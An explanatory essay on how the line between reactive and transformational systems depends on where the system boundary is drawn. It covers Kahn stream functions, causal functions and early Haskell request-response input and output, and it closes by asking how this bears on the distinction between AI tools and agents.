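# How the distinction between reactive and transformational systems depends on the system boundary, and what follows for tools and agents

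## Transformational systems, reactive systems and the boundary between system and environment

Computer scientists divide programs and machines into two kinds by how they interact with their environment. A transformational system receives its input, computes, returns a result and stops. A reactive system's role is to maintain an interaction with its environment, and it may never produce a final result. A compiler is transformational because it reads a programmer's source files, translates them into machine code and stops. A lift controller is reactive. Passengers can press buttons at any time, and the controller responds by starting and stopping the motor and opening the doors for as long as the lift is in service.

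Whether a machine is classed as reactive or transformational depends on what we choose to count as the machine, and over what period. An engineer could record a whole day of button presses and treat the recording as a single input, with the day's motor commands as a single output. Described that way, the lift controller resembles the compiler. People debating artificial intelligence make a similar-looking distinction between tools and agents, and there too it is unclear how much depends on the system and how much on the person describing it.

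### The definitions of 1985

Several researchers recognized reactive systems as a distinct kind of system in the early 1980s. Harel and Pnueli (1985) named them in *On the Development of Reactive Systems* and singled them out because engineers lacked a satisfactory way to describe how such systems behave. In *Statecharts in the Making*, Harel (2009) traces the idea to his consulting work on the electronics of the Lavi, a fighter aircraft under development at Israel Aircraft Industries. The engineers could give him the exact algorithm for measuring the distance to a target, but had much more trouble saying what happened when the pilot pressed a particular button. The answer depended on the flight mode and on what the weapons were doing, and the relevant clauses were hundreds of pages apart in a two-volume specification. By the fifth or sixth such question, the engineers had to call the air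 force, which could not answer the eighth or ninth either.

Reich (2016), in *Composition, Cooperation, and Coordination of Computational Systems*, quotes Harel and Pnueli's 1985 definitions. A transformational system accepts inputs, transforms them and produces outputs. A reactive system is repeatedly prompted by the outside world and must respond continuously. It "in general, does not compute or perform a function"; its purpose is to maintain a relationship with its environment. Pnueli (1990) later put the contrast in terms of termination, arguing that a reactive system is run for the interaction itself and not for a final result, so engineers should specify it by the sequences of states or events it generates while it runs. The lift controller became the stock example, so common that *Design Methods for Reactive Systems* calls it "ubiquitous" in its bibliographic remarks and gives no source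 for it.

A mathematical function assigns exactly one output to each input. *The Esterel v5 Language Primer* (Berry, 2000), a manual for a language designed for reactive programs, describes a small system with three input signals, A, B and R, and one output signal, O. The system emits O as soon as both A and B have occurred, and R resets it. If A arrives first and B follows, the system emits O when B arrives. If B had arrived first, it would have produced no output. So no function from the present input to the present output describes the system.

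Reich argues that reactive systems still implement functions, because any technical system proceeds in steps and nobody could build one without a function to implement. The function maps the current internal state and input to the next state and output. It has the form *f* : *Q* × *I* → *Q* × *O*, where *Q* is the set of internal states, *I* the set of inputs and *O* the set of outputs. In Berry's example, the state need only record which of A and B have occurred since the last reset. That state and the input B together determine the response.

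A third candidate is a function from the whole history of inputs to the whole history of outputs, which every deterministic reactive system has. Harel and Pnueli's remark is therefore correct if it concerns present inputs and present outputs, but it is false for every deterministic reactive system if it concerns either of the other two functions.

For Reich, the only remaining difference between the two kinds of system is how they relate to their environment, and he grants that Harel and Pnueli also locate the difference there. The user of a transformational system has access to its full function and can rely on getting the same result for the same input. A reactive system typically deals with several partners at once, each of which interacts with only part of it. A lift passenger on the third floor does not know which buttons people have pressed on the seventh, so the lift's behaviour looks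 partly arbitrary to them, even if the controller strictly follows its rule.

### Who sets the pace

Berry divides systems into three kinds. Transformational systems, such as numerical programs, payroll programs and compilers, compute output values from input values and then stop. Interactive systems, such as operating systems, databases and the Internet, interact constantly with their environment, but the computer controls the exchange, so a user who requests a service gets it when the system can provide it. Reactive systems, in Berry's narrower sense, must respond at the environment's pace, as the controller of an industrial process does.

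This usage conflicts with the older one. Pnueli counts operating systems as reactive, and *STATEMATE* (Harel, Lachover and colleagues, 1990), which describes a set of design tools, counts interactive software as reactive too. The wider sense is the useful one for questions about boundaries, because neither of Berry's continuing kinds of system has a natural end to its exchange. But pace matters too, and one machine can be both interactive and reactive in Berry's sense. A passenger who has called a lift waits until the car is free, but the car passes the sensor below each floor at its own speed, and a stop command that comes half a second late is useless.

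Berry concedes that no large system falls entirely into one category. A bank, for example, has payroll programs (transformational), access to client databases (interactive) and cash machines (reactive). He still recommends using the division to decide which programming tools suit each part.

Berry also ties the distinction between reactive and interactive systems to determinism. He defines a system as deterministic if the same sequence of inputs always produces the same sequence of outputs. He holds that determinism is the rule for reactive systems in his sense and that interactive systems are normally non-deterministic. His example is Unix, a family of operating systems. The core of Unix may well be deterministic internally, yet a user who runs the same commands twice can get different results, because other people are using the machine and the user cannot see how the system shares its resources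 among them. Whether the same code counts as deterministic therefore depends on where the analyst draws the system boundary, because that determines whether the input is one user's commands or everything that reaches the machine.

### What a boundary is

In *A Simple Approach to Specifying Concurrent Systems*, Lamport (1986) defines a system as anything that interacts with its environment in discrete steps "across a well-defined boundary". One example is an airline reservation system, whose boundary might be placed between the booking agents, who belong to the environment, and their terminals, which belong to the system. Another is a procedure in the programming language Pascal, a named piece of a program that other pieces can call. Its environment is the rest of the program, with which it interacts by responding to calls and by reading and changing shared variables. The solar system is not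 a system in this sense, because its motions are continuous and it has no well-defined environment with which it interacts.

As the Pascal case shows, a system's environment is whatever lies outside its boundary and exchanges inputs and outputs with it, whether that is the physical world or other code in the same file. Lamport's "might" in the airline case allows for a different boundary. If the booking agents count as part of the system, its inputs are travellers' requests at the desk rather than keystrokes.

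Lamport's main example is a soda machine that takes either two quarters or one half dollar. In state I the machine has no money. A quarter takes it to state II, and a second quarter takes it to state III. A half dollar takes it straight from I to III, where it dispenses a can and returns to I. The same diagram, he points out, could specify the entire machine with its coin box and rack of cans, only the control circuit inside, or only the program on the circuit's microprocessor. The diagram omits the interface, the means by which system and environment communicate. For the whole machine the interface consists of coins and cans, for the circuit it is voltages on wires, and for the program it is procedure calls. An analyst can therefore move the boundary inward and keep the same pattern of behaviour, even though what crosses the boundary changes.

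The diagram also has no arrow for a customer who inserts a quarter and then a half dollar. One can read this as forbidding the customer to do so, or as letting the builder make the machine do anything if it happens. Lamport says the choice doesn't affect how one writes or reasons about the specification. Some assumption about the environment is unavoidable, because nobody can build a machine that works properly whatever people do to it, which in Lamport's example includes using a sledgehammer on it. A description of a system therefore also partly describes its environment.

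The standard vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, as Reich quotes it, defines a system as interrelated elements "considered in a defined context as a whole" and separated from their environment. The word "considered" leaves much of the choice of boundary to the observer. Reich is stricter and accepts a boundary only where a function of the form given above ties together the states inside it, so that state and input at one moment determine state and output at the next. Two devices connected in sequence, with the whole output of one feeding the other, meet this condition and form a larger system. A buyer, a seller, a bank and a postal service that trade with one another do not, because none of them controls what the others do and their dealings leave each one's actions open. Reich's boundaries can also change from moment to moment. He says that when someone talks to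 him at close range, the speaker gains control of his eardrum, which belongs to the speaker's system for that time.

The two accounts are more similar than they seem. In both, the analyst chooses the boundary, but whether the choice is a good one depends on how the world is. Reich's requirements are stricter. Lamport would allow some groupings, such as the reservation system together with its human agents, that Reich counts as a system only if a rule of the required form also covers the people.

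### Three ways to move the boundary

An analyst can lengthen the period that counts as one input, as in the day-long recording of the lift. *Towards Compositional Feedback in Non-Deterministic and Non-Input-Receptive Systems* (2015) shows that the mathematics has to change very little. It models an ordinary program as a rule that turns any condition on the output into the condition on the input that guarantees it. It models a reactive system in the same way, except that the conditions concern endless sequences of values instead of single values. A specification can then relate an entire input sequence to an output, while the implementation still works step by step. The lift, for example, has to respond during the day, before the recording is complete. An analyst can also shorten the period. A compiler requests its source file from the operating system block by block and waits for each one,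 so over a few milliseconds it too is interacting with its environment.

Another option is to widen the system boundary to include part of the environment. If the passengers count as part of the system, their button presses become internal events, and almost nothing crosses the boundary. Some programming theories routinely do this. The 2016 paper *Programming in logic without logic programming* contrasts Harel, who sees a need for both kinds of system, with Shapiro, who reduces both to logic programs, meaning programs written as logical rules. Shapiro treats the external environment as a process whose behaviour another logic program specifies. Applying this approach to a real lift requires a rule for what passengers will do, and this is where Reich's stricter test becomes a problem.

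Last, the boundary can be drawn around a single component. The lift controller may contain a routine that takes the list of waiting calls, returns the number of the floor to visit next, and terminates. By itself the routine is transformational, although the controller around it is reactive. Isolating a component does not always make it transformational. Lamport's Pascal procedure can read variables that the rest of the program has changed since the last call, so its result may depend on a history that its arguments do not contain. Conversely, a program that returns a single answer may consist of parts that exchange messages with one another throughout its run.

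None of these moves alters the machine, so one could object that the controller stays reactive however anyone redescribes it. Harel and Pnueli define a reactive system by its *role*, meaning what it is supposed to do, and the building's owners did not install a lift to convert recordings of button presses into recordings of motor commands. This objection is stronger against the redescription based on a day-long recording than against moving the boundary inward, because components have roles too. The routine that picks the next floor is there to return a number, even though it is part of a machine that is there to keep carrying people up and down. Roles therefore settle the classification only after someone has specified which system or component to classify.

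### Tools and agents

In the debate about AI, a tool is a system that returns information on request and leaves action to its user. An agent is a system that selects actions over time in pursuit of a goal. Some people have proposed building only tools, arguing that they would be safer, so whether a system is classed as a tool or an agent can matter a good deal.

A tool in this sense looks much like a transformational system, and an agent like a reactive one. We can also move the boundary in the same three ways. We can consider a single answer from a language model or a month of answers. We can count the model alone or include the software that carries out the actions named in its output. We can leave the user outside the system or, if the user does whatever the program recommends, include the user, so that the user and program together select actions over time. However, the definition of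 an agent mentions a goal, and the definition of a reactive system does not. A lift controller interacts with its environment indefinitely, but few people would worry about its goals. If the distinction between transformational and reactive systems depends on the boundary, does the distinction between tools and agents depend on it too, or does the reference to a goal make that distinction independent of the boundary?

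## A running program described as a function on whole streams

A program that keeps a running total stores one number, which starts at 0. Whenever a number arrives, the program adds it to the stored number and outputs the new total. If it receives 3, 1 and 4, it outputs 3, 4 and 8. Another number may always arrive, so the program never finishes, which makes it a small reactive system. Its second output depends on the first input as well as the second, so it is not a function of the second input alone. The input 1 produced 4 in this run, but it would have produced 11 if the first input had been 10.

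However, the output is a function of everything the program has received. A stream is a finite or endless sequence of values in order of arrival, and computer scientists also call a whole stream a history. The input stream 3, 1, 4 always gives the output stream 3, 4, 8, because the *n*th output is the sum of the first *n* inputs. The program computes a stream function, which maps whole input streams to whole output streams.

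Kosinski's *Mathematical Semantics and Data Flow Programming* makes the same point about components with memory in general. It deals with dataflow programs, which are networks of operators that pass values to one another along fixed paths. An operator with memory may not be a function from an input to an output, Kosinski writes, but it is still a function from input sequences to output sequences. He excepts one operator whose output depends on timing, which he could not yet describe mathematically. One of his examples is a memory cell that accepts commands to read or write. If the cell initially contains Q and receives the commands read, read, write R, read, write S, write T, read, it outputs Q, Q, R, T. The "read" command produces three different answers, but the sequence of commands determines the sequence of answers.

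### Kahn's networks and the running total as a loop

Kosinski built on the work of Gilles Kahn, who in 1974 described networks of programs that run in parallel and send values to one another through channels. Each program, or process, is an ordinary sequential program with two extra commands. *A Formal Model of Non-determinate Dataflow Computation* (Brock, 1983) calls them *get*, which takes the next value from a channel, and *put*, which sends a value. A process that reads from an empty channel must wait. It cannot check whether a value has arrived and do something else if none has, so how fast each process runs cannot affect the values they send. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) describes Kahn networks as an important practical case in which parallelism causes no race conditions, meaning results that depend on which part runs first. Kahn could therefore treat each process as a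 function from the complete histories of its input channels to the complete histories of its output channels.

Brock builds the running total from two such processes. The process *plus* adds two streams value by value and stops when either runs out. The process *cons* takes the first value of one stream and puts it in front of another stream. With IN for the input, OUT for the output and X for the channel between the two processes, the network is:

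X = *cons*(0, OUT)

OUT = *plus*(IN, X)

X is therefore 0 followed by everything the adder has output. The adder's output returns as its second input, one place later, so each new input is added to the total of all the earlier ones. This is called feedback, an arrangement in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs.

Neither equation gives OUT directly, because each refers to the other. A pair of streams that satisfies both is a fixed point of the equations, since substituting the pair into the right-hand sides returns the same pair. Kahn's method finds the least fixed point, the one with the shortest streams. It starts with X and OUT empty and applies the equations again and again. For the input 3, 1, 4 the calculation runs as follows, with X updated before OUT in each round:

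| Round | X | OUT |
|---|---|---|
| Start | empty | empty |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0, 3 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 0, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 8 |
| 4 | 0, 3, 4, 8 | 3, 4, 8 |
| 5 | 0, 3, 4, 8 | 3, 4, 8 |

In round 1, *cons* can output 0 although OUT is still empty, and the adder adds this 0 to the first input. In round 2, the adder's output of 3 has come back through X and is added to the second input, 1. By round 4, the value 8 has come back too, but there is no fourth input to add to it. Round 5 changes nothing, so this is a fixed point. If the input were endless, the rounds would go on forever, each determining one more output.

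The equations don't specify when each process runs. Although the rounds resemble the program's actual run, it therefore takes a proof to show that the equations' least fixed point is what the network produces. *A Proof of the Kahn Principle for Input/Output Automata* (Lynch and Stark, 1988) gives such a proof for networks of state machines that communicate through named ports.

The word "least" matters when a loop has no starting value. Without the initial 0, the network reduces to OUT = *plus*(IN, OUT). If the input is 0, 0, 0, any stream of up to three numbers satisfies this equation, because adding 0 to a number leaves it unchanged. The least solution is the empty stream. A real network would also output nothing, because the adder would need its own first result in order to produce it. *Toward an Algebraic Theory of Systems* (2016) gives a simpler case, a system that copies its input to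 two outputs. Connecting one output back to the input gives an equation that every stream solves, and the least solution is again the empty stream.

Loops can also produce too much output. *Semantic Foundations for Deterministic Dataflow and Stream Processing* (Mamouras, 2020) considers a process that merges two inputs into one output, which is connected back to one of the inputs. A single item that enters this loop comes out and goes back in endlessly. Mamouras prevents this by dividing the computation into rounds. The process handles one batch of input per round, and its output returns to it only in the next round, when another batch has arrived.

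### More input can only extend the output

In the table, each round either lengthened the streams or left them alone, and never changed a value that an earlier round had produced. This follows from the prefix condition, which *cons* and *plus* meet and which Kahn requires of every process. A stream *s* is a prefix of a stream *t* if *t* begins with *s*. A function *f* meets the prefix condition if *f*(*s*) is a prefix of *f*(*t*) whenever *s* is a prefix of *t*. The running total meets it, since the input 3, 1 gives 3, 4 and the longer input 3, 1, 4 gives 3, 4, 8. Mamouras explains the condition by noting that a program cannot retract output it has emitted.

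A program that outputs only the grand total meets the prefix condition if we count an end marker as one more value in the stream. The function outputs nothing until the marker arrives and then outputs the total. Without the marker, it would map the input 3, 1 to 4 and the input 3, 1, 4 to 8, which breaks the condition because the one-value stream 4 is not a prefix of the one-value stream 8. No actual program could do this, since it would need some way of detecting the end of the input before it could output the total. A transformational system is therefore also a stream function, one that outputs nothing until it has received the end of its input.

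Kahn also required continuity, meaning that a function's output for an endless stream is the limit of its outputs for longer and longer finite prefixes of that stream. The prefix condition alone would permit a function that outputs nothing for every finite stream and 1 for every endless one. Nobody could see that 1, because it would come only after infinitely many inputs. *Toward an Algebraic Theory of Systems* reports that Kahn wanted to exclude such cases, although its own theory can include them.

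### Causal functions and tomorrow's price

The prefix condition constrains which outputs a program can produce, but it does not require the program to produce them promptly. For example, the tail function deletes the first value of a stream, so 3, 1, 4 becomes 1, 4. A Kahn process can compute it by reading one value, discarding it and then copying everything that follows. No process can do this if each output is due when the input in the same position arrives, because the first output must equal the second input, which has not arrived yet.

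Krishnaswami and Benton, in *Ultrametric Semantics of Reactive Programs*, illustrate the stricter requirement with a stock-trading program that receives a stream of prices and emits a stream of orders. Some functions from price streams to order streams make today's order depend on tomorrow's price. These are legitimate mathematical functions, because they assign exactly one stream of orders to each stream of prices, but Krishnaswami and Benton note that nobody can build them.

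The condition that excludes these functions is causality: the *n*th output may depend only on the first *n* inputs. Let *s*|*n* stand for the first *n* values of the stream *s*. A stream function *f* is causal if, for every *n* and every pair of input streams *s* and *t*,

*s*|*n* = *t*|*n* implies *f*(*s*)|*n* = *f*(*t*)|*n*.

A function that orders "buy" if the price will be higher tomorrow and "sell" otherwise fails the condition at *n* = 1. Two price streams that begin 100, 110 and 100, 90 agree in their first value, but the function's first order is "buy" for the first stream and "sell" for the second. The running total meets the condition at every *n*, because two streams that agree in their first *n* values have the same first *n* totals.

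Kosinski uses the word "causal" for the prefix condition. For functions that give exactly one output per input, this condition is equivalent to causality in the sense that the first *n* inputs fix the first *n* outputs. If such a function meets the prefix condition, its first *n* inputs produce *n* outputs, and further input cannot change them. The tail function meets the prefix condition but is not causal in this second sense, because its first *n* inputs produce only *n* − 1 outputs.

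Causal functions are a small minority of stream functions. Sprunger and Jacobs (2019), in *The differential calculus of causal functions*, show that choosing a causal function amounts to choosing one ordinary function for each length of input. The first function gives an output for each possible first input, the second gives an output for each possible pair of inputs, and so on. Suppose that trading lasts three days, each price is either high or low and each order is either "buy" or "sell". There are eight possible price streams and eight order streams, so there are 8⁸, or 16,777,216, functions from price streams to order streams. A causal function needs an order for each of the two possible prices on day one, for each of the four price sequences up to day two and for each of the eight up to day three. That makes fourteen choices between two orders, so there are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, causal functions,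 one in 1,024 of the total. With four days of trading, the proportion falls to about one in 17 billion.

Causal functions still include more than the functions that treat each input separately. Sprunger and Katsumata (2019) point out in *Differentiable Causal Computations via Delayed Trace* that even a running average is not a function of that narrower kind. Causal functions also describe digital circuits and recurrent neural networks, which carry internal state from one input to the next. To train a recurrent network, engineers commonly "unroll" it into Sprunger and Jacobs's series of ordinary functions, one for each length of input, because the usual rules for differentiating a function do not apply directly to a network with state.

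### From state machines to causal functions and back

Every deterministic state machine that gives one output per input computes a causal function, and for every causal function there is a state machine that computes it.

A state machine has a starting state and a step function of the form that Reich requires, *f* : *Q* × *I* → *Q* × *O*. At each step, the current state and input determine the output and the next state. By induction from the starting state, the first *n* inputs determine the first *n* outputs, so the machine computes a causal function.

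In *Advanced Component Interface Specification*, Broy expresses this argument as equations. Each state σ has its own stream function *F*σ. Given an empty stream, *F*σ returns an empty stream. Given an input *i* followed by a stream *x*, it returns *o* followed by *F*σ′(*x*), where *o* is the machine's output and σ′ its next state. For the running total, the state is the total so far. The function *F*₀ applied to 3, 1, 4 gives 3 followed by *F*₃ applied to 1, 4. That gives 4 followed by *F*₄ applied to 4, which gives 8, so the full output is 3, 4, 8.

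Conversely, for any causal function *F*, we can build a machine whose state is the input history so far. Its states are all the finite input sequences, and it starts in the empty one. When the input *a* arrives in state *w*, the machine moves to the state *wa*, which is *w* with *a* added at the end. If *wa* has length *n*, the machine outputs the *n*th value that *F* gives for any stream beginning with *wa*. The choice of stream doesn't matter because *F* is causal, so all such streams give the same *n*th value. The machine's outputs therefore agree with those of *F* at every step.

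For the running total, this machine would store 3, 1 and add up the whole list again when 4 arrived. After a million inputs it would hold a million numbers, although one would be enough. Sprunger and Jacobs, following earlier work by Rutten, describe a more compact kind of state, the function that remains to be computed. After the inputs 3, 1, this function outputs running totals that start from 4. The same function remains after 2, 2, so a machine can treat the two histories as one state. If we merge all histories that leave the same function, the running total needs one state for each possible total, as in the original program.

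Mamouras proves both directions for a wider class of streams and machines, in which input may arrive in batches of any size. His proof also requires that the machine's accumulated output not depend on how the input is divided into batches. The running-total program meets this condition because it outputs 3, 4, 8 whether 3, 1, 4 arrive separately or together. A program that outputs one sum per batch does not, because it outputs 8 if the numbers arrive together and 3, 1, 4 if they arrive separately. The condition limits how freely an analyst can lengthen the period that counts as one input. We can treat a day's input to the running-total program as a single batch without changing the accumulated output. For the program that sums each batch, the division into batches is part of the input, so a record that omits it does not determine the output.

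### What the stream function keeps

A causal function on whole histories takes the entire input as given, but it can still describe a program whose later inputs depend on its earlier outputs. Suppose the trading program's orders move the market, so that each day's price depends on the orders up to the day before. The first price does not depend on any order. It determines the first order, which helps determine the second price, which determines the second order, and so on. Exactly one history of prices and orders results.

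Krishnaswami and Benton call a stream function guarded if the first *n* inputs always determine more than the first *n* outputs. They prove that feeding any guarded function's output back as its input gives exactly one fixed point. The loop in the running total is guarded because of its initial 0, and the loop between trader and market is guarded because prices respond to orders a day late.

A function that is not causal can fail in the same environment. For example, a program that buys exactly when the price is about to rise might be connected to a market in which buying makes the next price fall and selling makes it rise. If the program buys, the price falls, so it should have sold. If it sells, the price rises, so it should have bought. The program and the market are each well-defined functions, but no history of prices and orders satisfies both.

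Describing a deterministic system as a causal function on whole streams loses none of its input-output behaviour. The function gives the system's response to every possible sequence of inputs, including those that an environment produces in reply to the system. The order of events is kept in the requirement that the function be causal. Without that requirement, a system described as computing "a function from input histories to output histories" might be impossible to build. For nondeterministic components, Brock shows that even a complete record of possible input and output histories can be insufficient.

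The claim also assumes that the input stream includes everything the system responds to. Broy points out that this can fail when a system has several input channels. Suppose a lift has one channel for calls from the third floor and another for calls from the seventh, and goes first to whoever pressed first. If each passenger presses once, each channel holds one call, whoever was earlier. The pair of streams is the same in both cases but the lift behaves differently, so its behaviour is not a function of that pair. Broy solves this by dividing time into intervals and recording which messages arrive on each channel in each interval. If the intervals are short enough, the two cases have different input histories, and the lift's behaviour is a function of its input history.

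The function also omits how the system does its work. For example, the running total's stream function doesn't show whether the program stores one number or a million. Lee (1997), in *A Denotational Semantics for Dataflow with Firing*, similarly criticizes Kahn's description of dataflow networks for omitting "firings", the separate steps in which a component consumes some input and produces some output. Almost all practical dataflow systems work this way. An engineer needs to know about these steps to schedule the work on a real processor, but someone who only wants to know what the system outputs can ignore them.

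### Specifying and programming with streams

Broy uses stream functions to specify components before anyone builds them. A specification describes what an outside observer could record and does not mention the component's internal states. One of his examples is an arbiter, a component that passes on messages and inserts clock signals among them. Its specification requires that deleting the clock signals from the output leave exactly the input messages, and that there be infinitely many clock signals. It does not fix where the signals go, so many behaviours satisfy it. To keep such specifications realistic, Broy requires that the input up to a given time determine which outputs are possible up to that time. This adapts the causality condition to specifications that can permit several outputs for the same input. Engineers can then specify components separately and work out what a network of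 them will do.

Dataflow languages such as Lustre, which engineers use for embedded control software, apply the same idea to programming. In many of these languages, every variable stands for a stream, and an operation such as addition applies to whole streams value by value. A single equation defines the running total as the input plus "0 followed by the total". This equation is Brock's network with *cons* and *plus* written as operators. The compiler turns it into a program that stores one number and updates it at every step.

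The designers of these languages choose basic operations that let programmers write only causal functions. Krishnaswami and Benton observe that an operation that puts a value in front of a stream is safe to include, but the tail function is not. Feedback needs a separate check. An equation that defined the total as the input plus the total, without the initial 0, would require the program to know each total before computing it. Compilers for synchronous dataflow languages typically reject such loops by examining how the equations refer to one another. Krishnaswami and Benton's language uses types instead. Each expression has a type that records how many steps in the future its value becomes available, and a stream's definition may use that stream's own value only from a later step. A definition that needs its own present value therefore fails the type check before the program runs.

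## Early Haskell: programs that issue commands but are written as functions

The trading program needed a price from the market before it could place its first order. Interactive programs in early versions of the programming language Haskell ran in a similar loop, except that the program issued the first request. Haskell is purely functional, which means its programs consist of mathematical functions that compute results and have no other effects. From version 1.0, in 1990, until version 1.3, in 1996, an interactive Haskell program was a function from a list of responses to a list of requests.

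*Tackling the Awkward Squad* (Peyton Jones, 2001) describes the conflict that Haskell's designers faced. A function has no side effects, yet people run programs to get side effects, such as a changed file or new pixels on a screen. Most languages allow a "function" that prints a character when the program calls it. That doesn't work well in Haskell because the language is lazy, meaning that it computes an expression only when something needs its value. In the paper's example, a list has two items, one that prints *a* and one that prints *b*. If the rest of the program uses only the length of the list, a lazy language never evaluates the items, so it prints nothing. The designers therefore kept side effects out of the language, but they still needed a good way to do input and output. They feared that people would otherwise regard Haskell as a toy, according to *A History of Haskell* (Hudak,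 Hughes and colleagues, 2007).

### One list of responses, one list of requests

The simplest solution that Peyton Jones considers is a function from an input text to an output text. A separate "wrapper" program, written in another language, fetches the input, applies the function and stores the result. All the side effects happen in the wrapper. This suits a transformational program, but the function has no way to read a second file, delete a file or open a network connection.

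The first version of Haskell kept the wrapper and gave the function richer inputs and outputs:

```
type Dialogue = [Response] -> [Request]
```

The square brackets mean "a list of" and the arrow means "a function from the type on the left to the type on the right". *Report on the Programming Language Haskell* (Hudak, Peyton Jones and colleagues, 1992), which defines version 1.2, specifies the possible requests. A program can request that the operating system read, write or delete a file, send text to the screen or supply what the user types. The response is *Success*, a piece of text (*Str*, short for "string") or *Failure* with a description of the error. The *n*th response is the reply to the *n*th request.

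A program can read the same file twice and get different contents, because someone else may have changed the file in between. The program is still a function, because the two versions are separate items in its list of responses.

The wrapper takes the next request from the program's output, carries it out and adds the response to the program's input. The two lists depend on each other, as the two streams in the running total did. The wrapper has to apply the function to a list of responses before any exist. Lazy evaluation makes this possible, because the wrapper can pass in a list of placeholders and the program can output any request that doesn't depend on a missing response. For writing such a wrapper in present-day Haskell, *Interpreting synchronized streams (pre-IO monad Haskell)* (King, 2020) suggests making each placeholder an unevaluated expression. When the program needs its value,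 the expression reads a request and produces the response.

### Reading a line and printing it back

The following program prompts the user for a line of text and prints it back. It is shortened from an example in the 1992 report.

```
main ~(_ : Str input : _) =
  [ AppendChan stdout "Type a line\n",
    ReadChan stdin,
    AppendChan stdout line ]
  where (line : _) = lines input
```

The square brackets enclose three requests. *AppendChan stdout* sends text to the screen, and *ReadChan stdin* reads text from the keyboard. The first line of the program is a pattern for the list of responses, which ignores the first response, names the text in the second *input* and ignores the rest. The tilde (~) delays checking the pattern until the program needs *input*. The last line of the program takes the first line of *input*.

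Suppose that the user types "hello". The run then goes as follows:

| *n* | Request from the program | What happens | Response from the operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *AppendChan stdout "Type a line\n"* | The prompt appears | *Success* |
| 2 | *ReadChan stdin* | The keyboard channel opens | *Str input*, with no characters available yet |
| 3 | *AppendChan stdout line* | The user types "hello" and the same word appears on the screen | *Success* |

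When the wrapper applies the function, no response exists yet. The program can still issue its first request, because the first two requests are the same whatever the responses are. The third request is also on the list from the start, although its text is still unknown. After the third response there are no more requests, so the run ends.

The user types during the third request, not the second, because *ReadChan* immediately returns everything the user will type during the run as one lazy text. Execution pauses only when something needs an actual character, which happens here when the operating system tries to print *line*. Programmers had to keep this in mind. In another example from the 1992 report, a program asks for two numbers and prints their sum. The second prompt doesn't depend on the first number, so a carelessly written version could print both prompts before the user had typed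 anything. Hudak and colleagues prevent this by having the program check that the first entry is a number before it prints the second prompt.

### Looking at a response too early

If we delete the tilde from the program, nothing appears on the screen. Haskell now has to check the pattern before it produces any part of the result, and the check requires the second response. That response can't exist until the program has issued the second request, and the program can't issue any request until the check is complete.

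The program without the tilde fails in the same way as the running total without its initial 0, because its least fixed point is also empty. The successful run in the table is another fixed point of this program, since it would issue exactly those three requests if it received those three responses.

The two versions produce the same requests for every complete list of responses whose second item is text, but they differ before the list is complete. Given no responses, the version with the tilde outputs a prompt and the other outputs nothing. A record of complete histories would not show this difference, but a stream function in Kahn's sense includes it because it also assigns an output to every unfinished input.

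The same mistake can occur partway through a run. The longer example in the 1992 report asks for a file name, prints the name and then displays the file. Its pattern has four tildes, one inside another. With only the outermost tilde, Haskell would check the whole pattern as soon as the program needed the file name, and the pattern requires the third response to be *Success*. That response comes only after the third request, which prints the name, so the program would show its prompt and then hang. *Lazy Lists and IO* (2007), a mailing-list message, describes a similar deadlock in a real program, which waited for the second response before it had sent the second request.

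### A function can make the first move

The traced program starts every exchange with the operating system, which only replies. A program can command the operating system to overwrite or delete files in the same way. It is still mathematically a function, because a function on lists can produce output before it receives any input. A program that never gets stuck is guarded, like the loop in the running total. Each of its requests depends only on the responses to earlier requests, so the first depends on no response.

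*About the lazy pattern*, a message on a Haskell mailing list, discusses a tutorial example in which two connected components are both functions from lists to lists, but only one can begin. The client is a function from responses to requests, and the server is a function from requests to responses. The client outputs an initial request and then computes each further request from the latest response. Suppose the initial request is 0, the server adds one to whatever it receives, and the client sends each response back as its next request. The requests are then 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The client begins because it outputs 0 when its input is empty, whereas the server outputs nothing. If the programmer forgets the tilde that makes the client's pattern lazy, neither component outputs anything for empty input, and the exchange never starts.

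A program can even issue commands without taking any notice of the responses:

```
main responses = [ DeleteFile "a", DeleteFile "b" ]
```

This is a constant function, which has the same output for every input. Few functions are simpler, but running this one deletes two files.

Whether the system deletes files depends on where we draw its boundary. The function alone only returns descriptions of commands, but the function and wrapper together delete files. With either boundary, the function initiates the exchange with the operating system, because the wrapper doesn't choose any of the requests and has nothing to carry out until the function supplies one. Something outside the program, such as a user or a timer, has to start the run. Once running, though, the program issues the first request, so it isn't passive even though it is written as a function.

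The 1992 report also describes the other participants as functions. Hudak and colleagues model the operating system as a function from requests and an initial state to responses and a final state. They allow it to be nondeterministic, since it may have to interleave requests from several programs. They call whatever is at the other end of a channel an "agent", including line printers, networks and human beings, and they model each agent as a function. The function for a user determines what the user types while reading what the program has printed. Since a person at a keyboard and a line printer can both appear in the model as functions, we can't tell from the functional form which participants are active.

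A program that takes the initiative may also be poor at reacting. A lift controller has to respond to button presses whenever they come, but a Haskell 1.2 program can detect an event only through the reply to a request. To handle calls from two floors in the order they arrive, it would need a request that merges several channels. The Haskell report includes one, *ReadChannels*, but it is optional.

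### Why the designers changed to monads

Peyton Jones lists three defects of the request-and-response scheme. The first is that ordinary users can't add a new kind of input or output, because this requires changing the *Request* and *Response* types and the wrapper. The second is that a program can easily get out of step with its responses. If we added a second line of greeting to the traced program and forgot to change the pattern, the program would look for the user's text in the reply to the greeting and fail. Haskell's type checker wouldn't catch the mistake, since all responses have the same type. The third is that a program hangs if it reads a response too early.

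The committee had an alternative from the beginning, continuation-based input and output, in which the programmer supplies each request with two functions, one that says what to do next if the request succeeds and one for failure. Hudak and colleagues recall in their history that the committee found the two schemes "functionally equivalent", since each could express the other. Most programmers preferred continuations because the code that handled a response stood next to the request. The committee nevertheless defined continuations in terms of lists, because the opposite definition needed memory proportional to the number of requests and time proportional to the square of that number.

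Version 1.3 replaced both schemes with monadic input and output. A monad is a general pattern for combining computations, which researchers borrowed from a branch of mathematics called category theory. In Haskell, a value of type *IO a* is an action that may do some input or output when the system performs it and then delivers a result of type *a*. With the actions *getLine* and *putLine* from Peyton Jones's notes, the traced program becomes:

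```
main = putLine "Type a line" >> getLine >>= putLine
```

The operator >> performs one action after another. The operator >>= also passes the result of the action on its left to the function on its right, so the user's line goes straight to *putLine*. The programmer no longer has to match responses to requests by their positions in a list, and the code that uses a result can't run before the action that produces it.

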